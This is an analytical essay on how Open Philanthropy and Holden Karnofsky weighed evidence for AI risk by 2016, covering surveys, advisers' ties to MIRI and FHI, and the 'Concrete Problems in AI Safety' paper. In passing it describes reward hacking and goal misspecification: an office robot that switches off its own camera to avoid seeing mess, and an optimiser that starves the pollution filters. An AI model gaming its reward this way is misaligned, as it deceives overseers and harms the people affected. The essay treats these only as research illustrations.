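- In the Edge discussion he credited the "more substantial arguments" to Bostrom and to the AI researcher Steve Omohundro.
- MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI*, a guide to a later set of essays, counts Russell, Omohundro and Tallinn among MIRI's advisers.

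Some of his interest dated from the late 1990s, before MIRI existed, when he ran a workshop called "The Big Picture" and came away thinking that most of his colleagues did not want to discuss the long-term effects of major advances in AI. His experience is independent evidence of the field's lack of interest, but it does not show that he had reached the argument about flawed goals on his own.

Stuart Russell's reasons matter more than his contacts. In an Edge comment that Open Philanthropy quoted at length in 2015, he noted that in ordinary optimisation, a system whose objective depends on only some of the variables it controls will often push the others to extreme values. One of those variables may be something people care about.

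For example, a factory might have 100 units of electricity to divide between its machines and the filters that keep its smoke away from the neighbours. The owner would be content with 95 for the machines and 5 for the filters, but tells the system only to maximise output. The system gives the machines all 100, because every unit that goes to the filters lowers output. This depends on the machines and filters competing for the same electricity. If the filters used none, the system would have no reason to turn them on or off.

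Anyone who knows a little mathematics can check Russell's optimisation example without trusting Bostrom. Russell's agreement is therefore good evidence that an incomplete goal leads to bad results, but weaker evidence that those results would be global and permanent. He did add that a capable system connected to the internet could affect humanity irreversibly, but that is a judgment about the system's power and doesn't follow from the example.

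### A familiar message with a new reception

Before *Superintelligence* was released, Karnofsky would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it, because they had paid so little attention to MIRI's version of its arguments. Instead, it received a great deal of praise, and his friends in machine learning gave him the impression that many of its points were new to their colleagues.

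The second observation was more useful, because people who first met an argument in 2014 could not have been suppressing a good reply to it in 2012. But Karnofsky heard through friends that people found the points new, and some of those people may have later thought of good replies.

The praise is harder to interpret. The most quoted public figures were Elon Musk and Stephen Hawking, and MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) describes their comments as apparently "heavily informed by *Superintelligence*". Neither was reporting a separate investigation. If Karnofsky was right that the book's message was nearly the same as MIRI's, the difference in reception must have come mostly from something else, such as Bostrom's clearer writing or his position at Oxford. This helps MIRI, because it suggests that people had not rejected its argument on the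 merits. But it also makes the praise weaker evidence for the argument, since people who ignored it because of MIRI's low standing may have accepted it because of Bostrom's high standing.

Karnofsky also became less confident that his distinction between tools and agents mattered, because he noticed that no AI researcher had used it to answer the book. But his colleagues' notes contained similar ideas. Russell had contrasted agents with theorem-provers, programs that only judge whether statements are valid, and thought that most dangers of a theorem-prover would depend on how willing people were to act on its results. Dietterich saw less benefit in giving machines autonomy over decisions that people can make slowly, and thought factories might do better with machines that pursue a fixed set of goals. Neither offered this as a reason to dismiss the risk, which supports Karnofsky's conclusion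 that the distinction was not an unstated objection among experts, but not the further conclusion that it was unimportant.

### The critics on Edge.org

Karnofsky and his staff looked for criticism of the book mainly in a discussion on Edge.org, a website where scientists and writers debate ideas. In *The Myth of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared belief in AI to a religion whose followers build pyramids for a god while an elite benefits. His complaint is about who gains from the idea, and it could be correct even if Bostrom's argument were sound.

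Eighteen people responded, among them the psychologist Steven Pinker, the geneticist George Church and the physicist Lee Smolin. The best-known AI researchers in the group were Russell and Rodney Brooks, a leading roboticist. Russell complained that many contributors were answering bad arguments, such as the claim that machines would spontaneously become conscious and evil, and ignoring the argument about a system that faithfully pursues a badly chosen goal. MIRI made much the same complaint and suggested that some participants had probably not had time to read the book.

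Open Philanthropy agreed with Russell, and its staff judged the discussion broadly representative of the case against worrying. They also pointed readers to a longer collection of objections and replies by Muehlhauser, and agreed with much of it, though they had not examined it closely. So those who judged the critics weak included Russell, who had ties to MIRI, as well as MIRI itself and its former director. Their judgment looks fair about the bad arguments, but weak criticism from people who had not read the book is little evidence of whether a strong criticism existed.

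The lack of a strong rebuttal from this group is only weak evidence that none existed. As a rough calculation, suppose that if one existed somewhere in computer science, there was a one in five chance that someone in the group would have produced it. The group would then be only 1.25 times as likely to produce no rebuttal if none existed as if one did (1 divided by 0.8).

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

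The conference was a better test of Karnofsky's guess that there were strong hidden counterarguments to arguments like Bostrom's. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* describes the meeting, called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges", which the institute held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Karnofsky's team had paused its investigation to wait for it. Researchers who understood the technology were there to discuss such arguments, so someone with a strong objection had a chance to raise it. Karnofsky concluded from the reports he received and everything else he knew that his guess "had been falsified".

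That is probably too strong. A good rebuttal might have had a three in four chance of surfacing there and reaching him. Hearing none would then be four times as likely if no such rebuttal existed. Combining this with the Edge discussion, and treating the two as independent, gives a ratio of 5, which lowers the chance of a good rebuttal from 50% to about 17%. The three in four estimate may be too high, because people who thought the subject silly had little reason to go to Puerto Rico for it. The host, the Future of Life Institute, also had a connection to the argument, since Tallinn had co-founded both it and the Cambridge centre.

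The reports of the conference came through people close to the funder. GiveWell sent Howie Lempel and Jacob Steinhardt as its observers. Steinhardt also signed the conference's open letter, which the funder then weighed as evidence.

The signatories recommended research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and linked to a document on research priorities that ranged from verifying software to the ethics of self-driving cars and the effects of AI on jobs. Superintelligence came up in a closing passage, which also quoted the 2008–09 panel's overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion, so people who shared that scepticism could sign in good faith.

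Signing the open letter did not commit a researcher to one view of AI risk. Russell, Mitchell and Dietterich all signed, less than a year after Mitchell had told GiveWell that advanced AI was probably not a significant concern for decades. Mitchell may have changed his mind, but he could have signed without doing so, because even in 2014 he thought it made sense to give the question a little attention. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun signed too. Hinton and Bengio later became the most prominent scientists warning that AI could threaten humanity, while LeCun became one of the best-known critics of that view. Bostrom, Musk, Omohundro and Tallinn also signed, so some of the endorsements came from people who had been promoting the argument all along.

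GiveWell's reading of the letter became more cautious over time. In March 2015 its staff took the letter as fairly clear evidence that a wide variety of people with relevant expertise saw real risks that researchers should prepare for. By August they were uncertain how many signatories meant to support work on loss of control specifically. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that he had never considered the letter a clear endorsement of Bostrom's arguments. These statements are consistent, since a person can see real risks in AI without accepting Bostrom's arguments, but they show that the letter supported a much broader claim than the one Karnofsky and MIRI had disagreed about.

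### Counting the letter both ways

In August 2015, Open Philanthropy was unsure whether the signatories actively supported research on loss of control, but its staff saw reason for concern either way. Active support would be a reason to take the problem more seriously. Without it, signing with no public disclaimer suggested a general lack of engagement. The staff took that as a reason to err on the side of concern and preparation, since people well placed to examine the issue might be failing to do so.

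This reasoning implies that nothing the signatories might have meant could have weakened the case, but evidence about a single claim cannot work like that. The probability someone gives a claim before learning the answer to a question must equal the average of the probabilities they would give it after each possible answer, weighted by how likely each answer is. Suppose that, given the signatures, there is a 10% chance that the problem Bostrom describes is real, and that the signatories were equally likely to have meant to support work on it or not. If learning that they meant to support such work would raise the 10% to 14%, learning that they did not must lower it to 6%.

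The two halves of the argument fit together only if they answer different questions. Whether the signatories agreed bears on whether the problem is real. Whether they had engaged bears on whether anyone will solve it in time. Suppose a real problem would go unsolved 30% of the time if leading researchers were working on it, and 80% of the time if they were ignoring it:

- with engaged signatories, the chance of catastrophe is 14% × 30%, or 4.2%;
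- with signatories who had not engaged, it is 6% × 80%, or 4.8%.

In this example, if the experts are disengaged, a funder should believe the argument less but worry slightly more. An extra grant would probably also achieve more, because there would be less work for it to duplicate. With other numbers, the result could easily be the opposite. For example, if the second case lowered the 10% to 2%, neglect would not make up for the drop.

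So the staff could defend their conclusion as advice about where to spend money. But they put the whole passage in a list of considerations that made the argument seem plausible or supported a broader case for treating AI as a source of catastrophic risk. The half about disengagement belongs with the evidence on how few people were working on the problem. In the list, the experts' indifference counts as support for a claim they had not examined.

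### When nobody is the expert

Karnofsky concluded from these events that no mainstream field could be considered "the locus of relevant expertise", and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the issues than Bostrom or MIRI's staff.

The point about missing expertise has support from Dietterich, who doubted the runaway scenario and so had no stake in excusing his colleagues' lack of interest in it. He had told Berger in 2014 that AI researchers might be no better placed to judge safety than the developers of jet propulsion were to say whether people would use it to break speed records or to build bombers.

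If computer scientists are not experts on the question, their indifference is little evidence against MIRI, and anyone looking for outside confirmation can take little from their approval. The conclusion that they are not experts also weakens some of the evidence that led Karnofsky to it. He had become confident that no strong rebuttal existed partly because machine learning researchers did not offer one. If a rebuttal would have to come from an economist or a historian of technology, its absence from a meeting of AI researchers is less surprising, and the estimate of three in four for the conference should come down.

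People who find an argument unconvincing usually move on after an afternoon, while those it convinces may spend years on it. The people who have thought most about almost any unusual idea will therefore tend to believe it. This does not make Bostrom wrong, and his long study of the problem is a reason to read him first. But a funder that defers to whoever has thought most about an idea will favour its supporters, unless it also looks for people who considered the idea carefully and were not convinced.

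Karnofsky also gave a reason to discount the other side. He had come to think that people who had achieved a lot in other fields were often too busy to reflect on such topics, or had adapted their habits of thought to their own work. This is plausible, and it probably describes many machine learning researchers in 2014. But anyone who accepts it needs a way to recognise successful sceptics who have thought hard about the subject, or they could use it to discount every sceptic.

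Open Philanthropy could have looked for confirmation without finding an expert on the whole question by dividing the argument into parts. Biologists could have said whether the gap between humans and their hominid ancestors was as small as Yudkowsky and Bostrom supposed, a claim the staff had admitted they had not documented. Economists could have commented on how quickly one company might pull ahead of the rest. Machine learning researchers could have judged whether a system trained by reward would learn the intended goal, and Steinhardt and Russell had already done some of this. This would not have confirmed the whole argument, but it might have exposed a serious fault in one part.

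### Trust in the community and trust in its arguments

Karnofsky had once distrusted his attraction to the people who introduced him to AI risk. He liked their explicit style of reasoning, and thought that both he and they might give too much weight to such arguments. For a time he tried to become more like people with obvious accomplishments and less like people who "speak my language" but achieve little.

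By 2016 Karnofsky had changed his mind on three subjects. He took AI risk seriously, thought much better of the effective altruism community, and had more hope for speculative projects that rest mainly on reasoning. He wrote in his summary that the changes had been driven partly "by each other". The AI case was one of the biggest reasons for his new opinion of the community, because what had once looked like a strange obsession now seemed to him an early insight. That opinion in turn made him more inclined to believe that the community had thought carefully about its arguments, including those about AI.

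Each step can be reasonable, but repeating the cycle risks counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the community is equally likely to be careful or ordinary, and a surprising claim has a 60% chance of being true if it comes from a careful community and 20% if it comes from an ordinary one. The claim then starts with a 40% chance of being true. If outside evidence arrives that is three times as likely if the claim is true, that chance rises to 67%, and the chance that the community is careful rises from 50% to 61%. Both figures now fully reflect the evidence.

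It would be a mistake to reason that a more trustworthy community makes the claim even more likely, and then apply the same evidence again starting from 61%. That would raise the probability to 71%, and repeating the process indefinitely would raise it to about 82%, without anyone learning anything new. In this example, one extra round does modest harm, and the inflation becomes serious only with further repetition.

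Karnofsky's account does not show whether or how often he counted the same evidence twice, but it does show which evidence he could have double-counted. He credited the community with bringing attention to AI risk and called the case a major candidate for a "hit". The signs of this success were largely the same ones that had changed his own mind, namely the book's reception, the conference and researchers' growing interest. Bostrom wrote the book, and an institute that Tallinn co-founded ran the conference. The community had shown that it could persuade people, but nothing had yet happened to show that it was right about the danger. Karnofsky acknowledged that the matter was "far from a settled case". Until it is settled, the AI argument's growing popularity should not be counted as evidence for it twice, once directly and once through the community's reputation.

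He had other reasons for trusting the community more, and they vary in how much they bear on AI:

- Open Philanthropy had investigated many causes and found most of the community's favourites outstanding, particularly farm animal welfare and biosecurity. This counts for something, though the investigations were not wholly separate from the community. Berger noted in 2014 that most people who thought broadly about global catastrophic risks had ties to it, and GiveWell had consulted Carl Shulman, a research associate at FHI.
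- Effective altruist organisations had grown, lasted longer than he expected and sent GiveWell donors and job candidates. This shows competence at running organisations, which he had doubted, and hardly bears on whether machines will pursue flawed goals.
- He had got to know some members better. He was particularly impressed by Shulman, who was broadly knowledgeable and read the literature as critically as GiveWell did. He thought his changing social circle had played only a minor part.
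- His reading of history had made him more hopeful about abstract reasoning. Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, reached conclusions that many of his contemporaries found repugnant, including support for women's equal rights and the decriminalisation of homosexual acts, and most of them now look right.

The historical evidence is the most independent of MIRI, but it transfers poorly to forecasting technology, which takes a different skill from the moral arguments Bentham was mostly making. Karnofsky also looked for famous scientists who had been badly wrong outside their own fields, linking to the chemist Linus Pauling's campaign for vitamin C as an example, and found fewer than he expected. He acknowledged the survivorship bias in this search, since looking among famous people leaves out forgotten people whose bold reasoning was wrong.

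Shulman's careful reasoning is probably the best of these reasons, because Karnofsky could observe it directly, without waiting to see whether the AI argument succeeded. It is evidence that the people making the argument are careful, but careful people can still be wrong about machines nobody has built. Without the repeated evidence, Karnofsky's case for believing the accident argument consisted mostly of the argument itself, a few technical additions by Russell and Steinhardt, and what he had learned about how machine learning systems are trained.

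He planned to spend more time investigating strange ideas that the community took seriously, and to require less proof that experts had merely failed to engage with them. He limited the damage that acting on trust could do by still refusing to bet on an idea he had not examined thoroughly. He also concluded that Open Philanthropy should make grants to help the community grow, and gave that work to Beckstead. The grants would make more people available to investigate such ideas, and more of those investigators would already be inclined to agree with the ideas.

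## The advisers and staff behind the 2016 judgement

Karnofsky thought that no academic field had expertise in the dangers of advanced AI, but he believed machine learning researchers could help him judge when it might arrive. He relied mainly on Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. He based his estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036 mainly on their judgement, and they also contributed to most of the other technical parts of the case. Several of the staff who worked on the case had come from MIRI or FHI.

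### How six researchers reached 10%

In the months before May 2016 the three advisers worked on a document about "core open problems" in AI, meaning kinds of reasoning that seem important and that people can do but researchers had not yet reproduced in a machine. Open Philanthropy invited three more early-career researchers, from universities and companies, to a meeting at its offices, and all six then worked on the document together. Karnofsky did not name the other three. He left it to the group to decide whether to publish, and by May they had not.

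The argument that leads from the list to the estimate has five steps:

1. Human intellectual work might depend on a great many specialised methods, or on a few general ones that the brain uses again and again. Karnofsky thought that neither neuroscience nor AI research could yet say which.
2. Deep learning gave some support to the idea of a few general methods. On a standard test of image recognition, the best system's error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.6% in 2015, against 5.1% for a trained person. Related methods improved speech recognition, learned Atari games and helped a program beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in the world.
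3. If a few general methods are enough, researchers can list the problems that remain and ask how hard each one looks.
4. The list did not seem especially long. Several problems might share a solution, or yield to better deep learning. None clearly needed decades of trial and error or a better understanding of the brain.
5. Taken together, the six researchers' own estimates pointed to a probability of 10% or more within 20 years.

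Karnofsky thought that one to three further breakthroughs as general as deep learning might be enough to produce transformative AI. He contrasted this with growing meat from stem cells, where anyone familiar with the subject can name several steps that would take years of experiments and regulatory approval.

The fourth step is the weakest, because the length of such a list depends on how the people writing it divide up the subject. One person might count "common sense" as a single problem and another as fifty. Karnofsky also acknowledged that the group might have missed many problems. Still, he wrote that he might have given a much lower probability if the list had been longer and more varied, or if the advisers had given lower odds.

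He did not publish the individual estimates or explain how he combined them. If five of the researchers had said 3% and one had said 50%, the average would be almost 11%, even though most of the group would have thought transformative AI very unlikely. The actual estimates may have been much closer together.

The choice of people could also have raised the figure. Karnofsky needed researchers who knew the latest work, could reason in probabilities, and would spend months on something speculative that was unlikely to help their careers. Someone who thinks transformative AI is a century away has little reason to volunteer. If half of all suitable researchers would say 15% and half would say 3%, the average is 9%. If those who say 15% are four times as willing to take part, the average among volunteers is 12.6%. Karnofsky feared that people who answer surveys are unusually enthusiastic about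 the technology, and this concern applies at least as strongly to researchers who spent months on the project.

### The survey from FHI

Of the surveys Karnofsky looked at, he thought the most useful was Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Both gave FHI as their affiliation. In 2012 and 2013 they sent a short questionnaire to four groups: attendees of a conference on the philosophy of AI, attendees of two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek AI association, and 100 of the most cited authors in the field. They asked each person for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of high-level machine intelligence, and how good or bad its long-run effect on humanity would be.

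| Group | Replies | Median year for 10% | Median year for 50% | Median year for 90% | Average chance of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 | 35% |
| General intelligence conferences | 72 of 111 | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 | 36% |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 | 19% |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 | 21% |
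| All | 170 of 549 | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 | 31% |

FHI did more than write up the survey. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the other two, so 115 of the 170 replies came from people who had attended these events. The invitation to the most cited authors said that Bostrom would use the answers in *Superintelligence*. Daniel Dewey and Carl Shulman, who both later advised or worked for Open Philanthropy, commented on drafts of the paper.

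These connections seem to have made little difference to the dates. The median year for a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence falls between 2020 and 2024 in all four groups. The groups differ much more about danger. The conference audiences put the chance of a bad outcome at about 35%, and the other two groups put it at about 20%. Karnofsky used only the dates, and only those given by the most cited authors, few of whom Müller and Bostrom expected to know the two of them. Using only that group was the right choice for someone worried about FHI's influence, though it reduced the sample to 29 people.

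The 71 who did not reply could have thought differently. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who had spoken at Müller's conference, refused to take part because he thought the questionnaire biased and "a waste of time". To check for a difference, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 non-respondents at random from two of the groups and pressed them by email, but only three answered. Two of the three were highly cited authors, and they expected the machines sooner than their group's average, though two people are too few to show much.

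Karnofsky distrusted off-the-cuff answers, and he thought respondents might be extrapolating from past progress and ignoring how fast money and researchers were entering the field. A survey average also gives every opinion equal weight, even if a few researchers are working on the approach that will succeed. This is a good reason to listen to people who know deep learning well, but any confident minority could make the same argument, and in 2016 nobody could be sure which minority was right.

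Expert opinion was unsettled. According to AI Impacts, researchers in the next survey, in 2016, put the 50% date at 2057 on a comparable question, later than in earlier surveys.

### Computing trends and earlier false alarms

One of Muehlhauser's reviews for Open Philanthropy covered attempts to predict when an affordable computer would match the processing power of a human brain. Karnofsky concluded from it that computers might already have done so, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. This removes a possible obstacle, but it is little evidence of whether anyone will know how to program such a machine.

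Muehlhauser also studied past forecasts, because critics often noted that AI researchers had been too optimistic before. He found one clear period of overconfidence, which ended in the mid-1970s. Karnofsky saw little sign of it afterwards, but he conceded that Open Philanthropy would quite possibly have believed the early forecasts at the time. The admission matters because Open Philanthropy relied on a few enthusiastic experts, and a similar funder in the 1960s would also have been talking to leading researchers.

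Muehlhauser's reviews gave Karnofsky many of his reasons for trusting surveys less, even though the surveys suggested early dates that would have helped MIRI's case. Muehlhauser's past leadership of MIRI is a reason to check his work, but it is somewhat reassuring that his conclusions here did not favour MIRI.

### What the advisers had heard from MIRI

On 27 October 2013 Karnofsky, Amodei and Steinhardt met Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser to discuss MIRI's strategy. MIRI (2014) described the three visitors as members of the effective altruism community. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, where Steinhardt was a graduate student in computer science. According to the transcript that MIRI (2014) released, Karnofsky began by saying that he often talked with the other two about what they saw as MIRI's bad strategy.

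The advisers therefore knew MIRI's argument but were not its followers. Steinhardt made his disagreement more specific three months later. In a conversation with Muehlhauser, notes of which MIRI (2014) published, he said that MIRI's cultural distance from other researchers might be a bigger problem than the difficulty of its ideas. To interest them, he would start with the harm that badly engineered systems can do and point out that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser replied that he had once drafted a similar version of the case, but that some people had not been excited by it.

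Their criticism makes their later agreement more informative, because they had shown that they could reject what MIRI told them. It is weaker evidence that the advisers' views were independent of each other's or of Karnofsky's. Amodei had joined the 2011 call with Tallinn, and by 2013 the two advisers and Karnofsky were exchanging views on MIRI. When Karnofsky asked Amodei and Steinhardt about AI in 2016, he had been discussing their opinions with them for years, so their answers probably count for less than two independent opinions.

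The advisers' contact with MIRI matters little for the 10% estimate, which came from their knowledge of deep learning, a field MIRI did not work on. That contact matters more for the accident argument, because the advisers were judging a worry that MIRI had put to them directly.

### Staff from the institutes

The funder's staff had closer ties to the two institutes than its advisers did. Dewey, Beckstead and Muehlhauser had all worked with at least one of the two, and Dewey, who ran the AI programme, had also worked at the Future of Life Institute. Of the people the 2016 posts describe as working on the cause, only Karnofsky is known to have started as a public critic of MIRI.

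| Person | Connection with MIRI or FHI | Part in the 2016 case |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | On the call with Tallinn in 2011; met MIRI in 2013 | 10% estimate; source for the misuse argument; suggested research areas; wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with five others |
| Steinhardt | Met MIRI in 2013 and spoke to Muehlhauser in 2014 | 10% estimate; points about speed, opacity and values; suggested research areas; co-author of the same paper |
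| Olah | None mentioned in the 2016 posts | 10% estimate; co-author of the same paper |
| Dewey | Worked at FHI; research associate at MIRI | Mapped the field; compiled the list of recent AI progress |
| Beckstead | Came from FHI | Gave significant time to the cause |
| Muehlhauser | Led MIRI | Reviewed surveys, computing trends and past forecasts |

Open Philanthropy presented its staff's connections as an advantage. Karnofsky thought the best protection against doing harm through careless work was to know the people who had thought most about the subject, and Dewey's past made that easier. Hiring from these organisations was also sensible, since few people elsewhere had any experience of the field in 2016. But a team recruited this way has already accepted that the problem is serious, so its agreement with the case is weak evidence that an open-minded newcomer would be convinced.

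### One adviser behind several premises

During its 2015 investigation, Open Philanthropy's staff judged the scientific standing of the people who signed the 2015 open letter partly from a conversation with Amodei. He was also their source for the claim that building up the field early could leave the world better prepared even if advanced AI was decades away. Amodei and Steinhardt, both advisers, supplied the point that research on long-term risks overlaps with work on present problems such as surveillance and autonomous weapons, then reviewed and approved the paragraph about it.

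Showing a paragraph to the adviser it came from is good practice because it catches mistakes in how the staff reported the adviser's view, but it doesn't establish whether that view was right. According to the same investigation, Amodei and Steinhardt found it plausible that success in some of the proposed research would reduce risk. Their approval was to be expected, since several of the proposals were theirs.

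Most of these contributions concern different claims, so they do not count the same opinion twice, but they do make the claims more likely to be right or wrong together. Suppose the case needs three claims to be true, and each has an 80% chance. If the claims are independent, there is about a 51% chance that all three are true and less than a 1% chance that all three are false. If they all depend on one person's judgement being good, those chances are 80% and 20%. A funder who relies on one excellent adviser may therefore be more likely to get everything right than one who relies on three unconnected people, but also much more likely to get everything wrong.

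The 10% estimate has a similar problem. Karnofsky thought recent progress in deep learning supported it. Dewey compiled the examples, choosing them by how impressive or surprising the advisers thought academic researchers found them. This excluded achievements that had impressed only the public, such as IBM's success on the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. But a list of only pleasant surprises will always make progress look fast. A more useful list would also have included problems on which researchers had expected progress and not made it.

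### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

The advisers' most visible contribution appeared in June 2016, six weeks after the announcement. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a machine learning system. They illustrated five research problems with an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

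- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because going straight through is quicker.
- Reward hacking: the robot gets its reward when it sees no mess, so it switches off its own camera.
- Limited supervision: it must tell sweet wrappers from lost phones, but it can't ask the staff about every object.
- Safe exploration: it tries out new ways of mopping and must avoid putting the wet mop in an electrical socket.
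- Changed circumstances: it has learned to clean offices and then has to work in a factory.

Side effects and reward hacking come from giving the system the wrong goal. With limited supervision, the designer can recognise the right behaviour but cannot check it often enough. Unsafe exploration and distributional shift can cause harm even when the goal is good, because of how the system learns.

Side effects show why the problems are harder than they look. A designer could subtract points for breaking the vase, but nobody can list everything a robot might damage. One general solution is to penalise the robot for any difference between the room's current state and its starting state, but this gives it a reason to stop people from changing anything. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, so that the robot isn't penalised for changes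 other people make. But doing nothing can be disastrous when a robot is halfway through carrying a heavy box. Amodei and colleagues suggested using a safe but mediocre way of doing the job as the comparison, and letting the robot improve from there.

The paper drew some of its problems, but little of its method, from MIRI and FHI. Amodei and colleagues listed both institutes under "Futurist Community" and noted that MIRI had studied a few of the same issues at a more philosophical level. They described reward hacking as a generalisation of the older "wireheading" problem. They thought extreme scenarios about superintelligence were unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and could make it needlessly speculative. Olah (2016) announced the paper for Google in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion* and called most earlier discussion of AI safety "very hypothetical and speculative".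 That description would cover much of the work that first brought the subject to Karnofsky's attention.

Checking the six authors one by one shows how far the paper was from an outside opinion:

- Dario Amodei, then at Google Brain, Google's deep learning group, was one of Karnofsky's three advisers. He had worked at the Chinese company Baidu's laboratory in Silicon Valley the year before. By August he had moved to OpenAI, as the Future of Life Institute (2016) noted when it interviewed him, and Open Philanthropy began to fund OpenAI the following year.
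- Chris Olah, also at Google Brain, was another of the three.
- Jacob Steinhardt, at Stanford, was the third.
- Paul Christiano, at Berkeley, had written the blog posts whose approach Karnofsky listed among promising research in May. A grant from the Future of Life Institute's programme, which Open Philanthropy had helped to fund, supported his work on the paper. He did a minority of it as a contractor, including at OpenAI.
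- John Schulman, at OpenAI, does not appear in Karnofsky's May posts.
- Dan Mané, at Google Brain, does not appear in them either.

In a short note on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Karnofsky (2016) disclosed that four of the paper's authors were friends and technical advisers of Open Philanthropy. He did not name them, but the fourth was most likely Christiano. The authors thanked Karnofsky, Dewey, Beckstead and Toby Ord of FHI for helpful discussions.

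"Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which Karnofsky linked from his May announcement two days after it appeared, strengthened his claim that useful work existed, because a reader can judge its five problems and proposed experiments without trusting anyone. But it should not count as a further endorsement. Amodei and Steinhardt had suggested research areas in 2015, told the staff that success in them might reduce risk, and then published a fuller version of some of the same ideas in the paper. A reader who began with a 10% probability that the work was useful, and treated these as three separate pieces of evidence, each twice as likely if it was, would end at 47%. Counting the advisers' opinion once gives 18%, plus whatever the paper's own arguments add.

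MIRI's newsletter praised the paper as a "very promising new AI safety research agenda". Because its authors had rejected MIRI's way of working, the praise is some evidence of the paper's merit, but MIRI also stood to gain from anything that made AI safety respectable.

A reader could accept every problem in the paper without accepting Karnofsky's case. Amodei and colleagues said that the risk of larger accidents was "more difficult to gauge", and most of their examples would matter to any company that wanted a reliable robot. The paper showed that researchers had useful work to do on accidents, but it gave little new evidence about the chance of a global catastrophe.

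### Karnofsky's defence of relying on friends

Karnofsky knew that his reliance on the three advisers looked bad. He said that they were close friends, were early in their careers and did not represent the field, and that relying on them too heavily was risky, but he gave several reasons for relying on them anyway.

His main argument was that the advisers had broken the AI question into parts and examined each one at length, which most survey respondents probably had not done. Forecasters generally accept that this helps with hard questions, and he had found at GiveWell that working through a cost-effectiveness calculation raised considerations he would otherwise have missed. He could also listen to the advisers argue, and he learned more from that than from a number on a form. Other researchers may have been having similar discussions, but he had access only to these.

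He considered all three to be at the cutting edge of machine learning, and thought it would be foolish to disregard what he had learned from them because they were friends. Ideally, he would have brought together leading researchers from many fields and used a method such as Delphi, in which experts give estimates, see the group's reasons and revise. He doubted that enough of them would take part, and thought the process might take years. In the meantime, he had described his conclusions to other researchers, in confidence and often briefly, and saw few signs that these researchers found them clearly unreasonable.

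These are good arguments for listening to the advisers. Friendship has no bearing on whether a person understands neural networks, but it does influence which experts a funder hears from and how hard it presses them. Karnofsky admitted that his intuitions about which abilities would be hard to reproduce were far behind the advisers' thinking, so he was poorly placed to press them on those points. Unlike people answering a survey, people who talk for months also tend to converge, which makes their agreement weaker evidence for an outsider.

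He acknowledged that the 10% estimate depended on his belief that the advisers were strong researchers who thought sensibly and reported other people's views accurately. He had formed that belief through a great deal of contact with them, and he did not expect outsiders to share it unless they became experts themselves or built similar relationships. The estimate was therefore a reason for Open Philanthropy to act, but much weaker evidence for anybody else.

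### The echo chamber

Karnofsky called the risk of an "echo chamber" a continuing concern but not a fatal one and referred readers to the essay on hits-based giving.

There he defended taking advice from friends, and considering them for grants, with his own case as the example. He lived in a house with friends who shared his interests, and he spent much of his time with the people whose judgement he most respected. If he barred them from advising him or seeking grants, he would lose some of the advice he valued most. Since a few projects would account for most of a funder's impact, missing one of them because a friend had suggested it could cost more than making several bad grants. He accepted that this raised the risk of poor judgement, and described how Open Philanthropy tried to limit it. In the AI case, its staff followed some of these precautions better than others:

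- Disclose relevant connections to the people making the decision. Karnofsky did this, and told the public too.
- Look hard for other views and the best counterarguments. The staff did look, and contacted researchers they did not know, including likely critics. But the core discussions on timing involved the three friends and three researchers who joined them.
- Make sure key staff understand the issues themselves, where practical. This was only partly possible, since Karnofsky could not judge the list of core problems without the advisers.
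- Ask how relationships might be distorting one's view. Karnofsky raised the question publicly, though he could hardly answer it by himself.
- Get advice from staff without such ties. The posts do not say who this was, and the colleagues most involved in the AI work had ties of their own.

The defence is weaker for confirming ideas than for finding them. A friend who suggests a neglected problem helps the funder, who can then investigate it. But when the same friend also helps estimate how urgent the problem is, the funder needs some other check. Karnofsky could have asked two or three well-informed sceptics to write their own list of core problems and their own odds, then published the gap between the two sets of estimates. He said he hoped to bring in a wider set of researchers, so he saw the need, but he set the priority first.

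### The 10% estimate ten years later

In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, Dewey (2017) restated the estimate for transformative AI as a more than 10% chance by 2036, because a forecast that always looks 20 years ahead can never be proved wrong. As of October 2026, about half of that period has passed, and no system meets Karnofsky's detailed definition of transformative AI. People still do most of the world's work, much of it physical, and AI has not yet caused a change as large as the industrial revolution.

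Even so, the advisers' reasoning has held up well. They thought a few general methods might take AI a long way, and one family of models now writes software, translates, answers medical questions and works through mathematical proofs. Most of these models use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. It is a fair candidate for one of the few further breakthroughs Karnofsky had in mind. The one core problem he named as a possible cause of delay was unsupervised learning, which means learning from data that isn't labelled with the right answers. Language models do most of their learning this way, by predicting the next piece of text.

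Forecasts for the next ten years still vary widely, partly because answers depend on how the question is asked. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* (2025), a post on a forum for effective altruists, reports that the institute's experts gave a 28% chance to a scenario in which AI is a useful assistant but does not have a transformative impact. The other 72% covers faster scenarios, not all of which would meet Karnofsky's definition. The post also recalls an earlier survey in which a change of wording altered the median estimate of the risk of human extinction by a factor of 750,000. Even so, 10% by 2036 was a bold figure in 2016 but looks cautious on most current forecasts.

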